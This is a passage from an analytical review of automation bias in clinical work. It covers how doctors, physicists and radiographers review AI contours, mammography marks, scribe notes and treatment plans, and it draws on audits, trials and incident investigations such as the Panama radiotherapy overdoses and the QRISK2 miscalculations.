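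According to Sánchez, Gaube and colleagues ran a 2021 experiment in which they gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. This supports the objection and suggests that "automation bias" may be a misleading name for a more general tendency to follow advice when unsure.

Changing the label leaves out some features of automation. Clinical software can offer a suggestion for every patient, often before the clinician has formed a view, and it may have been right hundreds of times in a row. Colleagues usually give advice less often. An experiment would have to include a long run of correct suggestions to find out whether the trust this builds adds to the effect.

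The same doubt applies to contours. The physicians in Essen might have corrected the misplaced outline just as incompletely if a colleague had drawn it. An experiment could settle this by giving one group an outline from software and another group the same outline labelled as a colleague's. The cause of the error makes no difference to the patient, but it affects the choice of remedy, because a warning that AI can be wrong is unlikely to help much if doctors are equally drawn to any outline already on the screen.

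### From many errors to few

The experiments differ in where the wrong outputs came from and what the researchers compared them with.

| Study | Source of the errors | How common they were | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guberina and colleagues | Registration software | All 13 test areas | Same areas, better starting outline |
| Arjmandi and colleagues | Commercial contouring product | As they occurred in randomly selected patients | Drawing by hand |
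| Dratsch and colleagues | Invented suggestions | 12 of 40 mammograms | Right suggestions on other mammograms |
| Taib and colleagues | Commercial mammography product | 28 of 60 cases | Same cases without AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | Researchers' changes to a language model's advice | 3 of 6 patients | Unaltered advice |

In all of these studies, experts did worse when they started from a worse output or, for the prostate, from the software's output instead of a blank scan. The studies have different weaknesses, so those weaknesses are unlikely to explain this result. Experience reduced the effect in some studies, but experienced people made the same kinds of mistake.

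The size of the effect in a working clinic is much less certain. Apart from the prostate study, the experiments included far more errors than a clinician would normally see, and some used errors that no real product had made. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiments show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong AI output but do not provide a realistic estimate of the harm.

The effect of wrong outputs on overall sensitivity depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a product misses one cancer in ten, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those cancers, as they did with Lunit. That lowers sensitivity across all cancers by 3.2 points. Readers would still detect more cancers overall with the product if its marks raised detection of the other nine in ten by more than about 3.6 points. In the experiment, the software missed 35% of the cancers, so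 the same loss would lower overall sensitivity by about 11 points.

The 32-point loss on each missed cancer could be larger in a clinic, where readers rarely see the product fail and may check it less. It could also be smaller, if real patients make readers more careful than test images do.

Evidence from actual screening is encouraging about the total number of cancers found. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two readers per mammogram. Some readers may well have passed over cancers that the software missed, but screening with AI support still found more overall. The trial also reorganised the readings, with 44% less work for the readers, so the software's marks may not explain the whole difference.

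That result doesn't apply directly to contouring. Software that reads mammograms is often right, and the reader then loses nothing by following it, but a contour is almost always slightly wrong somewhere, so a reviewer who corrects too little can leave a small error in nearly every patient. Of the five studies, only the prostate study used a product's ordinary errors in patients the researchers had not chosen because the product failed on them. Both oncologists in that study outlined the prostate less accurately with the software than by hand.

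## Records of editing and approval in routine use

Experiments show that wrong outputs can mislead experts, but they don't show how reviewers behave in ordinary work. Hospital records provide some evidence of that. Many systems keep both the software's output and the version the reviewer approved, so a clinic can count the edits and measure their size. Time stamps may also show how quickly reviewers made them. Errors occur at their usual rate in these records, and the reviewers usually aren't taking part in a test.

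A log doesn't include the right answer, though, so a low edit rate can mean that the product is good or that the reviewer is careless:

edit rate = share of outputs that are wrong × share of those the reviewer changes + share of outputs changed without need

Suppose two clinics each approve 1,000 contours after correcting 50 of them, so both logs show an edit rate of 5%. In the first clinic, only those 50 contours were wrong. In the second, 200 were wrong, and the reviewers approved 150 of them uncorrected.

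An edit also does not prove that the reviewer fixed the error, since the physicians in Essen left most of the error in place when they edited. Clinicians did better in tests of the open-source contouring product described in *OSAIRIS* (2024). Their edits removed 72% of the errors in head and neck outlines and 81% of those in prostate outlines.

### Fewer edits over time

Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, followed a large London department for 18 months after it introduced a commercial contouring product. Every two months they ran a script that compared the software's outlines with the approved ones. The audit covered 1,255 patients and about 40 members of staff. The share of outlines left unchanged rose from 21.5% to 40%, mostly after the first two months.

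Some of the rise came from changes to the department's practice and its software, not from how carefully people reviewed. The department changed how it outlined the top of the thigh bone to match the software, set the software to draw the spinal cord 1 mm larger, and received an improved model for one of the heart outlines. With those organs excluded, the unedited share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

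The researchers also measured how much people changed the outlines, using the surface Dice score, which is the share of two outlines' surfaces that lie within a set distance of each other (here 3 mm). With the same organs left out, the average score stayed about the same throughout, so the edits that people stopped making were probably small.

Staff gave two reasons for editing less. They had become more consistent with one another because the software followed the guidelines closely, and they had stopped correcting parts of an outline that were too far from the target to affect the plan. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends leaving such parts uncorrected. Mason and colleagues say they don't know whether the change was a conscious decision or automation bias, and think it was likely both.

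The audit also shows why a clinic needs to measure the size of edits as well as their number. Staff edited 85% of bladder outlines, but most of those edits were tiny, since the average surface Dice score for the bladder was 0.98. The number of edits alone might have suggested a poor product or very thorough reviewers.

The script helped find software faults. In one two-month period, the product outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients, and the department reported this to the vendor. The script also picked out unusual patients, such as one with transplanted kidneys, and a few outlines that a person had edited incorrectly. Mason and colleagues found that in all the outlying cases where the software had failed, someone had corrected the outline or the mistake had no clinical impact.

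That offers limited reassurance, because an edit log can reveal a software fault only if a reviewer has already noticed it. The script looked for large differences between the automatic and approved outlines. If a reviewer had approved an outline of only half an oesophagus without changing it, the two versions would have matched and the script would not have flagged it.

### One radiographer at a time

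Department averages can also hide a single careless reviewer. In a pilot study at a cancer centre in Cyprus, presented in the poster *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues examined the edits of four radiographers separately. The researchers compared automatic and approved outlines for more than 400 patients treated in 2023 and 2024, then compared the results with data from *commissioning*, the clinic's testing of the system before first use. For 13 of 14 structures, the approved outlines were closer to the software's in routine work than at commissioning. For the brain, one radiographer corrected about as much as at commissioning and the other three corrected less.

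In July 2024 the researchers showed the radiographers their interim results. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average surface Dice score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, meaning he or she was editing much more. Doolan and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced automation bias.

This shows that feedback can change behaviour, but ten days cover few patients, and the researchers don't report whether the new outlines were better. If the large edits were necessary, earlier patients may have been treated using outlines that needed the same corrections. If the edits were unnecessary, the radiographer was now spending time on them to appear diligent. The clinic would want to know which was true before showing such figures to all its staff.

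Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026), in *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, studied five radiation therapists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute who had edited automatic outlines for 195 head and neck patients. For each therapist and organ, the researchers selected the approved outlines with the least, median and most editing. All five therapists then rated these outlines as acceptable or not, without knowing who had edited them.

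One therapist edited the left parotid, a salivary gland, much less than the others. That therapist's outlines of the gland had the lowest ratings: on average, 2.2 out of three were judged acceptable. Another therapist made unusually large edits to the oral cavity, and those outlines also averaged 2.2. A clinic that rewarded heavy editing could therefore make its outlines worse. But three outlines per person and organ is a small sample, and colleagues may share mistakes. Two researchers who took part in both this study and the Cypriot one work for Inpictura, which makes the monitoring software used in both.

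In *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, Nealon, Han and Kry (2024) applied a method from factory quality control to the outlines of 500 head and neck patients. They flagged any outline whose edits were more than three standard deviations from the norm. The share flagged ranged from 1% for the brain to 11% for the left optic nerve, and the causes included unexpected patient positions and dosimetrists who disliked the software's style. The researchers also plotted how much each of five dosimetrists edited each organ's outlines over time. Editing declined in 27 of 150 plots, which they describe as possible automation bias. Some of these declines will have occurred by chance, so the 27 plots are more useful for deciding what to check than for counting biased reviewers.

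The time reviewers spend editing could help to separate the explanations. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations for radiologists on outlining structures in images, suggests that reviewers may be showing automation bias if the outlines they approve become more similar to the same model's output while they spend less time adjusting them. Reviewers who have learned where the software is reliable would produce the same pattern, so it is best used as a reason to have someone redraw a few outlines independently and compare them.

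### Checking the approved outlines against fresh ones

Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023), in *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, compared automatic outlines with the planners' edited versions when their clinic introduced the software for MRI-guided pelvic radiotherapy. In the first 30 patients, planners left about 96% of the image slices unchanged for the thigh bones, 60% for the bladder and 68% for the rectum. The researchers considered this a substantial saving of work.

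To test whether the saving had made the outlines worse, three expert planners drew outlines from scratch for ten patients treated before the software arrived and ten treated after. They didn't know which group a patient belonged to. The table gives the Dice scores between their consensus and the outlines used for treatment.

| Organ | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Right thigh bone | 0.91 | 0.93 |
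| Left thigh bone | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bladder | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Only the results for the rectum got worse, and that change wasn't statistically significant. An experienced planner also reviewed the outlines used for treatment and found errors in four slices, from two patients, all of low potential importance. Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that automation bias was present but did little harm to treatment planning.

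The conclusion fits the data, but with ten patients in each group, the dose comparison could easily have missed a real shift of 2 Gy. The highest dose to the rectum differed between the treatment outline and the experts' outline by an average of 0.1 Gy before the software was introduced and −0.9 Gy after, and individual patients varied by about 2.5 Gy around those averages.

In a larger study covering a longer period, Wang, Xu and colleagues examined rectal cancer treatment at a Beijing hospital that trained its own contouring model (*Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, August 2026). They first ran the model on scans from 50 patients treated before the hospital had the software, whose doctors had drawn all the outlines by hand. The automatic and hand-drawn outlines of healthy organs had an average Dice score of 0.80. In 50 later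 patients, whose doctors had started from the same model's outlines, the score between the automatic and approved versions was 0.88. The score for the target hardly changed, from 0.87 to 0.88.

The software was the same in both groups, so the approved organ outlines had moved towards it. The researchers say that the oncologists "may have received guidance from the system". Part of the rise would occur even with perfect review, because an acceptable edge that a reviewer leaves alone matches the software's exactly, while an equally acceptable hand-drawn edge would differ by a millimetre or two.

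After the hospital replaced the model in December 2024, the scores rose to 0.95 for organs and 0.93 for the target. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to a better model. To check this, they had six oncologists outline 21 other patients. Different pairs of oncologists outlined each patient by hand, from the old model's outlines, and from the new model's. Working from the new model's outlines took 17 minutes on average, compared with 41 by hand. The results were also closer to the reference outlines, with a target Dice score of 0.94, compared with 0.91 by hand.

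Arjmandi and colleagues found the opposite for the prostate, where two oncologists were less accurate with the software. The difference could be due to a better model or to the reference outlines, which were the hospital's own approved treatment outlines and came from the same review process as the others. If any of those 21 patients' doctors had started from the software's outlines, the reference would be biased towards oncologists who did the same.

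### Choosing between two plans

Whole plans are harder to edit than outlines, so researchers have to look at which plans doctors choose. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients*, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) gave oncologists in Toronto two plans for each prostate cancer patient, one made by a person and one by a machine-learning program, without telling them which was which. The oncologists preferred the machine's plan 83% of the time for 50 patients who had already finished treatment, and 61% of the time for 50 new patients who would receive the chosen plan.

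The share of machine plans that the oncologists considered acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%. They seem to have applied a similar minimum standard in both phases but weighed the alternatives differently when their choice affected a patient's treatment. Tom Purdie, a physicist and one of the researchers, suggested in an interview that when two plans were equally good, physicians chose the one that looked more like those they had used before (Borfitz, 2021, *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*).

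Temerty Medicine's *AI Outperforms Humans in Creating Cancer Treatments* (2021), an announcement from the researchers' university, presents the result as a sign that doctors may not always trust AI. But the oncologists could have distrusted the plans for being machine-made only if they recognised the machine's style. The two phases also involved different, though similar, groups of patients. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch for related technology, but the drop doesn't make their product look good.

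The study matters here mainly as a warning that approval rates from commissioning tests on past patients may not hold afterwards.

### Signing a slide without seeing all of it

In automated cervical screening, the software selects what the reader sees, whereas a radiotherapy reviewer can scroll through the whole scan. A laboratory spreads cells from the cervix on a glass slide, and traditionally a trained reader searches the entire slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. Automated systems scan the slide first and direct the reader to selected *fields of view*, small areas that may contain abnormal cells. If those areas look normal, the reader can sign the slide as negative without looking at the rest.

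Two things then have to go right:

detection rate = share of abnormal slides where the software selects abnormal cells × share of those that the reader recognises

If the software selects abnormal cells on 95% of abnormal slides and readers recognise 90% of what it selects, the laboratory detects 85.5% of abnormal slides. More careful readers could raise that to 95% at most, because they can detect the other 5% only by searching the whole slide.

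*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial in Manchester of automation-assisted reading of cervical samples. Samples from women aged 25 to 64 were read either by hand only or both by hand and with automated assistance. The double readings let the researchers compare the two methods on the same slides. They counted how many cases of CIN2 or worse (at least moderately abnormal tissue, confirmed by biopsy) each method found.

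Automated assistance found about 8% fewer of those cases than manual reading. According to LabMedica's *Manual cytology preferred to automatic method*, productivity rose by 60% to 80%, but cost-effectiveness was about the same and the gain in specificity was inconsequential. The researchers advised against using the technology for primary screening. Readers also preferred the manual method because they found the assisted one monotonous, a problem for a task that depends on attention.

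The overall loss doesn't show whether the software failed to select the abnormal cells or the readers failed to recognise them. A laboratory would need to know which, because selection failures call for better software and recognition failures call for better conditions for the readers. One of the two systems in the trial also put some slides in a "No Further Review" category, which would receive no human check. The researchers assessed those slides separately.

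American rules limit how fast people may do this work. A reader may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, which works out to 4.8 minutes per slide over the eight-hour day used in the rules. A slide can count as half if the reader reviews only what the software selected. Hologic's page for a current digital product, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, advertises this "0.5 slide equivalent" as increased workload potential. At that rate, the limit is 200 slides a day, or 2.4 minutes each. Hologic's instructions (2024) add that the laboratory's technical supervisor should set a limit for each person, so the legal maximum isn't meant as a target.

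The FDA classified Genius as a new type of device in its *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, and MLO's *Hologic announces FDA-cleared digital cytology system* reported the clearance in February 2024. The system photographs the whole cell area in focus, and an AI algorithm picks out the objects it classifies as most relevant. The reader sees these objects in a gallery, according to Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System Instructions for Use* (2023). The image of the whole area goes to a server, which could make it easier for a laboratory to check later for cells the gallery left out.

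Hologic tested both parts of the detection formula. Researchers compared the gallery's contents with a reference diagnosis for each slide in one study and tested the complete product with readers in another. On its web page, the company instead emphasises speed, citing laboratories that report 46% to 60% less review time. Some of those figures are relative to Hologic's older imaging system and others to manual reading. They don't measure how many abnormal slides the readers missed, and MAVARIC's results don't establish this for Genius because the trial tested older software.

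### Drafts from AI scribes

AI scribes are programs that draft the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. The doctor who signs the note was in the room, so unlike most reviewers, she can compare the draft with her own memory.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted the mistakes in 565 notes from three commercial scribes. The researchers produced the notes by running 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products. No clinician had edited or signed the notes, so the count measures the mistakes a signing doctor would have to catch and doesn't show how many would remain after sign-off.

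The study used AI models to propose possible errors and then to try to refute them. In 177 notes (31.3%), at least one proposed error was not refuted. Two products wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient urgently needed. The scribes had no access to patient records, and some filled gaps with invented names, sexes or dates. Excluding these identity and date errors, the share of notes affected is 24.8%.

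The number of errors found depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. If a hospital compares two scribes' published error rates, any difference may therefore be due to different definitions of an error.

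Two clinicians checked samples of the results. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, but also judged all 13 rejected candidates mixed in with them to be genuine errors. The researchers acknowledge that this check can't show whether nearly all the flags are right or the clinicians tend to accept whatever is flagged.

A hospital could find out what sign-off adds by comparing each draft with the signed version and the recording. Doctors do notice some problems when asked to look. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. But those physicians were evaluating the software, which is a different task from signing notes at the end of a working day.

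### Insurance denials signed in bulk

Time records are most informative when they show that a proper review was impossible. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. The system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

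At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Nobody can consider a patient's circumstances that quickly, so no further evidence about the doctors' attention is needed. The review time doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system used simple sorting rather than AI, sped up payment for routine, low-cost services, and didn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. But a patient could still have to pay for a test she had already had. The company's best defence is that a simple matching rule may be accurate enough to need no individual review, in which case the doctor's signature only makes it look as if one took place.

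California later passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025 and bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Unlike the rules for cervical slides, the law does not limit how many cases a reviewer may decide in a day, so a regulator who suspects bulk approval would have to look at the insurer's time records.

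## Incident reports and accident investigations

Unlike edit logs, incident reports identify real errors, but only those that somebody noticed. Many radiotherapy departments ask staff to report accidents and *near misses*, which are mistakes that someone catches before they harm a patient. Researchers can then work out which check should have stopped each mistake and whether it did.

### What a check could catch and what it caught

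In 2012, Ford and colleagues used a collection of 4,407 incidents to estimate what share of errors each routine check could have caught. The physics plan review was the most effective single check and could have caught 63%, while several checks combined could have caught 97%.

These figures assume that the person doing a check notices everything it could reveal. On that assumption, a physics review can catch a plan made on the wrong CT scan, because the physicist has access to the scan's details. But no physicist noticed that error in the experiment with mock charts.

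Gopan and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also studied what the review caught in practice. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of the Physics Pre-Treatment Plan Review for Detecting Errors* (2015), an early report of their work, covers 139 potentially serious near misses that began before the physics review and came to light during it or later. The review could have caught 73 of them (53%), but physicists caught 31 (22% of the 139) and missed the other 42. Most of the 73 errors arose during treatment planning, so the physics review was the first check that could have found them.

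Physicists in this study caught 42% of the errors they could have detected, compared with 67% of the planted errors in the mock charts. The true rate could be higher than 42%, because a physicist who spots a mistake may ask the planner to fix it without filing a report. It could also be lower, because errors that no one ever discovered are missing from the reports.

### Errors that turned up at the next check

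*Failure mode and effects analysis for errors detected during pretreatment physics plan* covers 1,406 plans that physicists at a department in Taipei checked in 2019 and radiation therapists checked afterwards. The physicists found 201 errors and the therapists found another 140, so the physicists found 59% of the total. That share varied greatly with the type of error. The therapists' numbers below are calculated from percentages in the paper.

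| Error | Found by physicists | Found later by therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong handwritten distance for moving the patient into position | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong dose in the treatment record system | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong plan or beam name in the record system | 7 | 21 |
| Missing or wrong image for positioning the patient | 3 | 61 |

The physicists did not necessarily miss everything the therapists found. The department later required planners to transfer the positioning images before the physics review, which suggests that some images weren't there yet when the physicists looked. That is less likely to explain the wrong doses.

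The 59% also leaves out any errors in planning settings that the physicists missed, because the therapists didn't recheck those settings. The physicists found 49 errors in them, such as in the beam energy or the correction for the density of the treatment couch.

The researchers measure the review's effectiveness by the share of plans in which the therapists found no errors, which was 90.3%. This measure makes the review look more effective than it was, because at least 78% of the plans had no error that either group found and would have reached the therapists in that state even without a physics review.

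### One reviewer's finds

*Errors detected during physics plan review for external beam radiotherapy* (Siebert, Hirt and colleagues, 2022) lists the 110 errors that a single physics reviewer at a German university hospital found in 1,056 radiotherapy plans over 14 months. The researchers judged that 41 of them could have harmed a patient. The planner and a senior doctor had already looked at each plan together on screen and accepted it.

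The most common potentially harmful error was a wrong angle for the images that therapists take to position the patient (19 cases). It would probably have meant repeating an image, which adds a little radiation. Five plans had the wrong dose or number of sessions because a physicist had mistyped a paper prescription or the prescription was unclear. The most common harmless error was a wrong label on a beam (24 cases).

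Siebert and colleagues conclude that the review filters out errors effectively, but their data can't show this. Their list of about 41 potentially harmful errors caught by the reviewer would be the same whether the planners made about 61 such errors and 20 got through (a 67% catch rate) or they made about 98 and 57 got through (42%).

The same problem affects the finding that staff shortages made no difference to the number of errors. Overworked planners might have made more mistakes while an overworked reviewer caught a smaller share of them. The potentially harmful errors that the reviewer found more than once don't include a wrong target margin. The clinic may rarely have made that mistake, or this reviewer, like two of the five physicists in the prostate experiment, may not have looked for it.

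An error that does no obvious damage can stay out of the records for years. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) mentions a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent, England, that gave 1,045 patients too little radiation between 1982 and 1990 because staff had not fully understood or tested their planning system. The cancer came back in 492 of these patients, but cancer sometimes returns after correct treatment too, so an underdose can be harder to notice than an overdose, which causes injuries that doctors may recognise.

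Accident investigations cover far fewer errors than incident databases, but investigators can reconstruct what each person saw and signed.

### Panama: doubled treatment times

In 2000 the National Oncology Institute in Panama City gave all its external beam treatments with one machine that used a radioactive cobalt source. The dose depended on how long the beam was on, so the planning software, from the American company Multidata, calculated a treatment time for each beam. Staff put shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue and traced each block's outline into the software. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of experts after the accident, and most of what follows comes from the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001).

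The software accepted up to four blocks per beam when it produced a dose map, but one oncologist wanted a map with five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, knowing that this would lower the dose by a few per cent. In August 2000 they found that the software would accept several blocks traced as if they were one. They drew a loop along the inner edges of all the blocks, then another along the outer edges.

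The software calculated about the right treatment time when the second loop ran in the opposite direction from the first, but about twice the correct time when both ran the same way. The IAEA team reproduced the fault with a single small block in one corner of the beam, so the number of blocks wasn't the cause. Experts from MD Anderson also reproduced it and suspected that the software was mishandling scattered radiation, but they could not fully explain the error.

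The 28 patients whom the institute identified as overexposed received 10% to 105% more radiation than their doctors had prescribed. According to Borrás, a medical physicist who took part in the investigation for the Pan American Health Organization, 23 of them had died by August 2005, at least 18 from the effects of radiation.

A second physicist checked and signed each patient's chart. This check confirmed that the first physicist had copied the prescription and the computer's results correctly, but did not cover whether the results were right. The software gave no warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in the correct positions, as it did after a correct entry.

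The printouts contained two clues, the treatment time and the dose map. For one patient, the time was 1.01 minutes instead of 0.50. Borrás argues that the physicists would have found the problem sooner if they had noticed the unusual shape of the dose map's curves. The IAEA team was less sure, because the difference was not so obvious when a plan combined several beams, as all of these did. The treatment time seems a fairer test of whether staff could have caught the error, since anyone who compared a few charts could have seen that some patients were being treated for twice as long as others. But the machine treated 70 to 80 patients a day, and nobody had the job of making that comparison.

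In November 2000, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review their plans. The physicists found nothing wrong in the charts because they again assumed the computer's times were correct. They did not discover the error until March 2001. Repeating the check added almost nothing, as the theory of dependent checks predicts, because both checks relied on the same mistaken assumption.

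One patient stopped treatment after six sessions because of bowel problems and went to a private centre, whose physicist also worked at the institute. The physicist repeated the error by taking the old, incorrect treatment time and adjusting it for the strength of the centre's machine. The patient received a total of 93 Gy instead of the intended 65 Gy.

Even measuring the dose did not reveal the problem. In February 2001, while the overdoses were still going on, auditors used the software to plan test treatments, delivered them to a tank of water and measured a dose within 2.1% of the prescribed amount. The auditors had tested only beams with no block or one block, and they did not know that the physicists had changed how they entered several blocks into the software.

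A hand calculation of the treatment time would have exposed the error. When the Pan American Health Organization received a copy of the chart of a patient who had died, its physicists calculated from it that the patient had received 94 Gy instead of 40 Gy. The institute's physicists had compared the software's times with hand calculations when the system was new, but no written procedure required them to do so for each patient or after a change of method, and staff assumed that the computer was right. A test in a water tank would also have revealed the error if the physicists had entered the blocks in the new way.

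Multidata described the software in its manual as a "decision support system" and told users to verify the results "through independent means", which the physicists had not done. But the manual gave no instructions for tracing the blocks, and the software accepted an entry that it could not handle. The FDA later found that Multidata had received at least six complaints about miscalculations with certain block shapes and that the latest version could still make the same error. Dworetzky (2016) reports in *FDA to radiologists* that a 2003 court decree barred the company from designing and manufacturing devices, and that the FDA later found it had violated the decree.

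In Panama, prosecutors charged three physicists but not the institute or its oncologists. In November 2004 the court sentenced two of them to four years in prison and acquitted the third. It also barred the two from their profession, for seven years according to Borrás and for at least four according to the magazine Baseline. A manager at Multidata told Baseline he thought they had been negligent. La Estrella de Panamá's *The low cost of lives* describes how a judge later replaced the prison terms with fines. The article also lists the third physicist as convicted, which conflicts with the earlier reports.

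The court had some basis for blaming the physicists, who had introduced a new method without testing it. But according to AuntMinnie's *Panama to review employee sanctions following nuclear accident* (2001), patients and physicians objected that the first official penalties punished individuals when procedural failures were more to blame. The evidence supports their objection, because the hospital's double check could not detect a wrong calculation, and replacing the people who signed would not have changed that.

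### Glasgow: a number with a new meaning

In January 2006, Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old with a brain tumour, received 19 overdoses of radiation at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow. Her dose was 58% higher than prescribed, according to BBC News' *Radiation report identifies error* (2006). She died that October. The inspector who investigated the case later attributed her death to the tumour, in the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016).

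The Scottish Executive's official investigation, *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment*, identified the principal cause as "a single erroneous entry" on the paperwork for Norris's treatment plan, as Reuters reported in *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose*. A software upgrade had changed what a number meant, and an inexperienced planner used it in the old way.

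As a simplified example, suppose a planning system gives the machine setting that delivers 1 Gy, and staff multiply it by the dose for each session. After an upgrade, the system gives the setting for the whole session, but the paper form stays the same. If someone multiplies as before, a patient who should get 1.6 Gy per session gets about 2.6 Gy.

A reviewer of such a form sees a plausible number in the right box. If she checks only the arithmetic that follows, she finds no mistake, because the error is in what the first number represents. To find it, she has to check in the planning system what dose the setting delivers, or recalculate the setting from the prescription.

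Senior staff checked Lisa Norris's plan and missed the error. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment* (2010), a summary of the report, lists ineffective double-checks and gaps in supervision among the causes. It also mentions that the hospital's training and documents had not kept up with changes to its systems. A reviewer trained on the old system could easily have misread the number the same way the planner did.

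According to BBC News, the error was discovered because the same planner repeated it for another patient, and someone noticed that time. If the planner had made the mistake only once, the hospital might never have found it.

The causes in the summary mostly concern the department, although the planner's inexperience featured prominently in the press coverage. Managers had put an inexperienced planner in a position where one wrong entry could reach a patient, and they had upgraded the software without making sure the paperwork still matched it.

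### Wrong heart-risk scores in general practice

British general practitioners use a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease in the next ten years. The score helps them decide whether to offer treatment such as a statin, which lowers cholesterol. TPP, a software company, built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its commercial record system. In April 2016, TPP found that the calculator was misreading some coded entries in patients' records.

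According to an official letter published by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, QRISK2 scores could have been wrong since 2009 if the calculator had filled in the patient's details from the record. The error did not affect scores if the GP cleared the form and typed in the details, nor did it affect the online version.

Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports that only a "handful" of patients would need another appointment because their scores had wrongly crossed a treatment threshold. Some scores were too high and others too low. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, considered the overall risk to patients low.

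A GP could not easily recognise a wrong score. If the screen showed a man's risk as 8% when the correct figure was 12%, he would wrongly fall below the 10% threshold for offering a statin. Both figures are plausible for the same man, and examining him would not reveal which was right. Waiting would not reveal it either, because on either figure he would probably go ten years without a heart attack or stroke. In Panama, the patients' injuries eventually led the physicists to the error, but no single patient's outcome could have done so here.

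Understanding the formula would not have helped the GP either, because the formula was correct and the program gave it the wrong data. This matters for rules that rely on professionals being able to review the basis for a recommendation, such as the FDA's exemption for some cardiovascular risk software. If the misread entries appeared on the form, a careful GP could have compared them with the record, but the calculator filled in the form to save her that work.

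Someone had to enter the same patients into the online calculator and compare the scores to expose the error. GPs could do this without access to TPP's code, but a GP seeing one patient had no reason to calculate the same score twice. TPP was better placed to run a large batch of records through both versions, and could have repeated the test after every change to the software.

TPP reported the fault to the authorities itself. According to Management in Practice, the MHRA was contacted on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that the MHRA had the tool disabled and that TPP sent GPs to the online version. The regulator did not rely on GPs to check the scores more carefully. TPP fixed the fault in June.

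Responsibility was less clear than in Panama. TPP told Pulse that SystmOne presented the calculator as "an advisory tool", implying that the decision remained with the GP. Another person quoted in the same article described it as "the tool we've been told to use". GPs also had to do much of the corrective work, contacting the affected patients and reassessing some of them. NHS England (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient towards the cost.

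## Trials of ways to improve the review

In Panama, the physicists rechecked the charts and still found nothing, because they checked the same things in the same way. To do better, a reviewer needs something new, such as a prompt to look in a particular place, experience of what an error looks like, or a second opinion. Besides workload limits and feedback on edits, researchers have tried checklists, practice cases, confidence signals, explanations and changes to the order of work. Most trials measured how many errors people found or how accurate their answers were. Few also counted false alarms, so some of the improvement may come from reviewers simply objecting more often.

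### Checklists

A checklist is meant to catch errors that a reviewer could recognise but doesn't think to look for. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested two versions on plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant. The first had 90 items, drawn from general professional recommendations for plan review and from the failures the researchers expected from this system.

Eight physicists at MD Anderson, each with at least two years' clinical experience, first reviewed ten automatically generated plans in their usual way. Five plans contained a planted error: treatment of the wrong side of the body, an unidentified isocentre, a target that did not match the prescription, a dose scaled too high or too low, or a misplaced reference point. Two weeks later, they used a checklist to review ten new plans with similar errors. They found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of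 40 (88%) with it.

Two kinds of error seem to account for the whole gain. Detection rose from 25% to 75% for wrongly scaled doses and from 50% to 100% for wrong targets. With eight physicists and one error of each kind per set, that means they found four more errors of each of these kinds. They found 21 of 24 errors of the other three kinds both times. A few well-chosen items may therefore have produced most of the gain.

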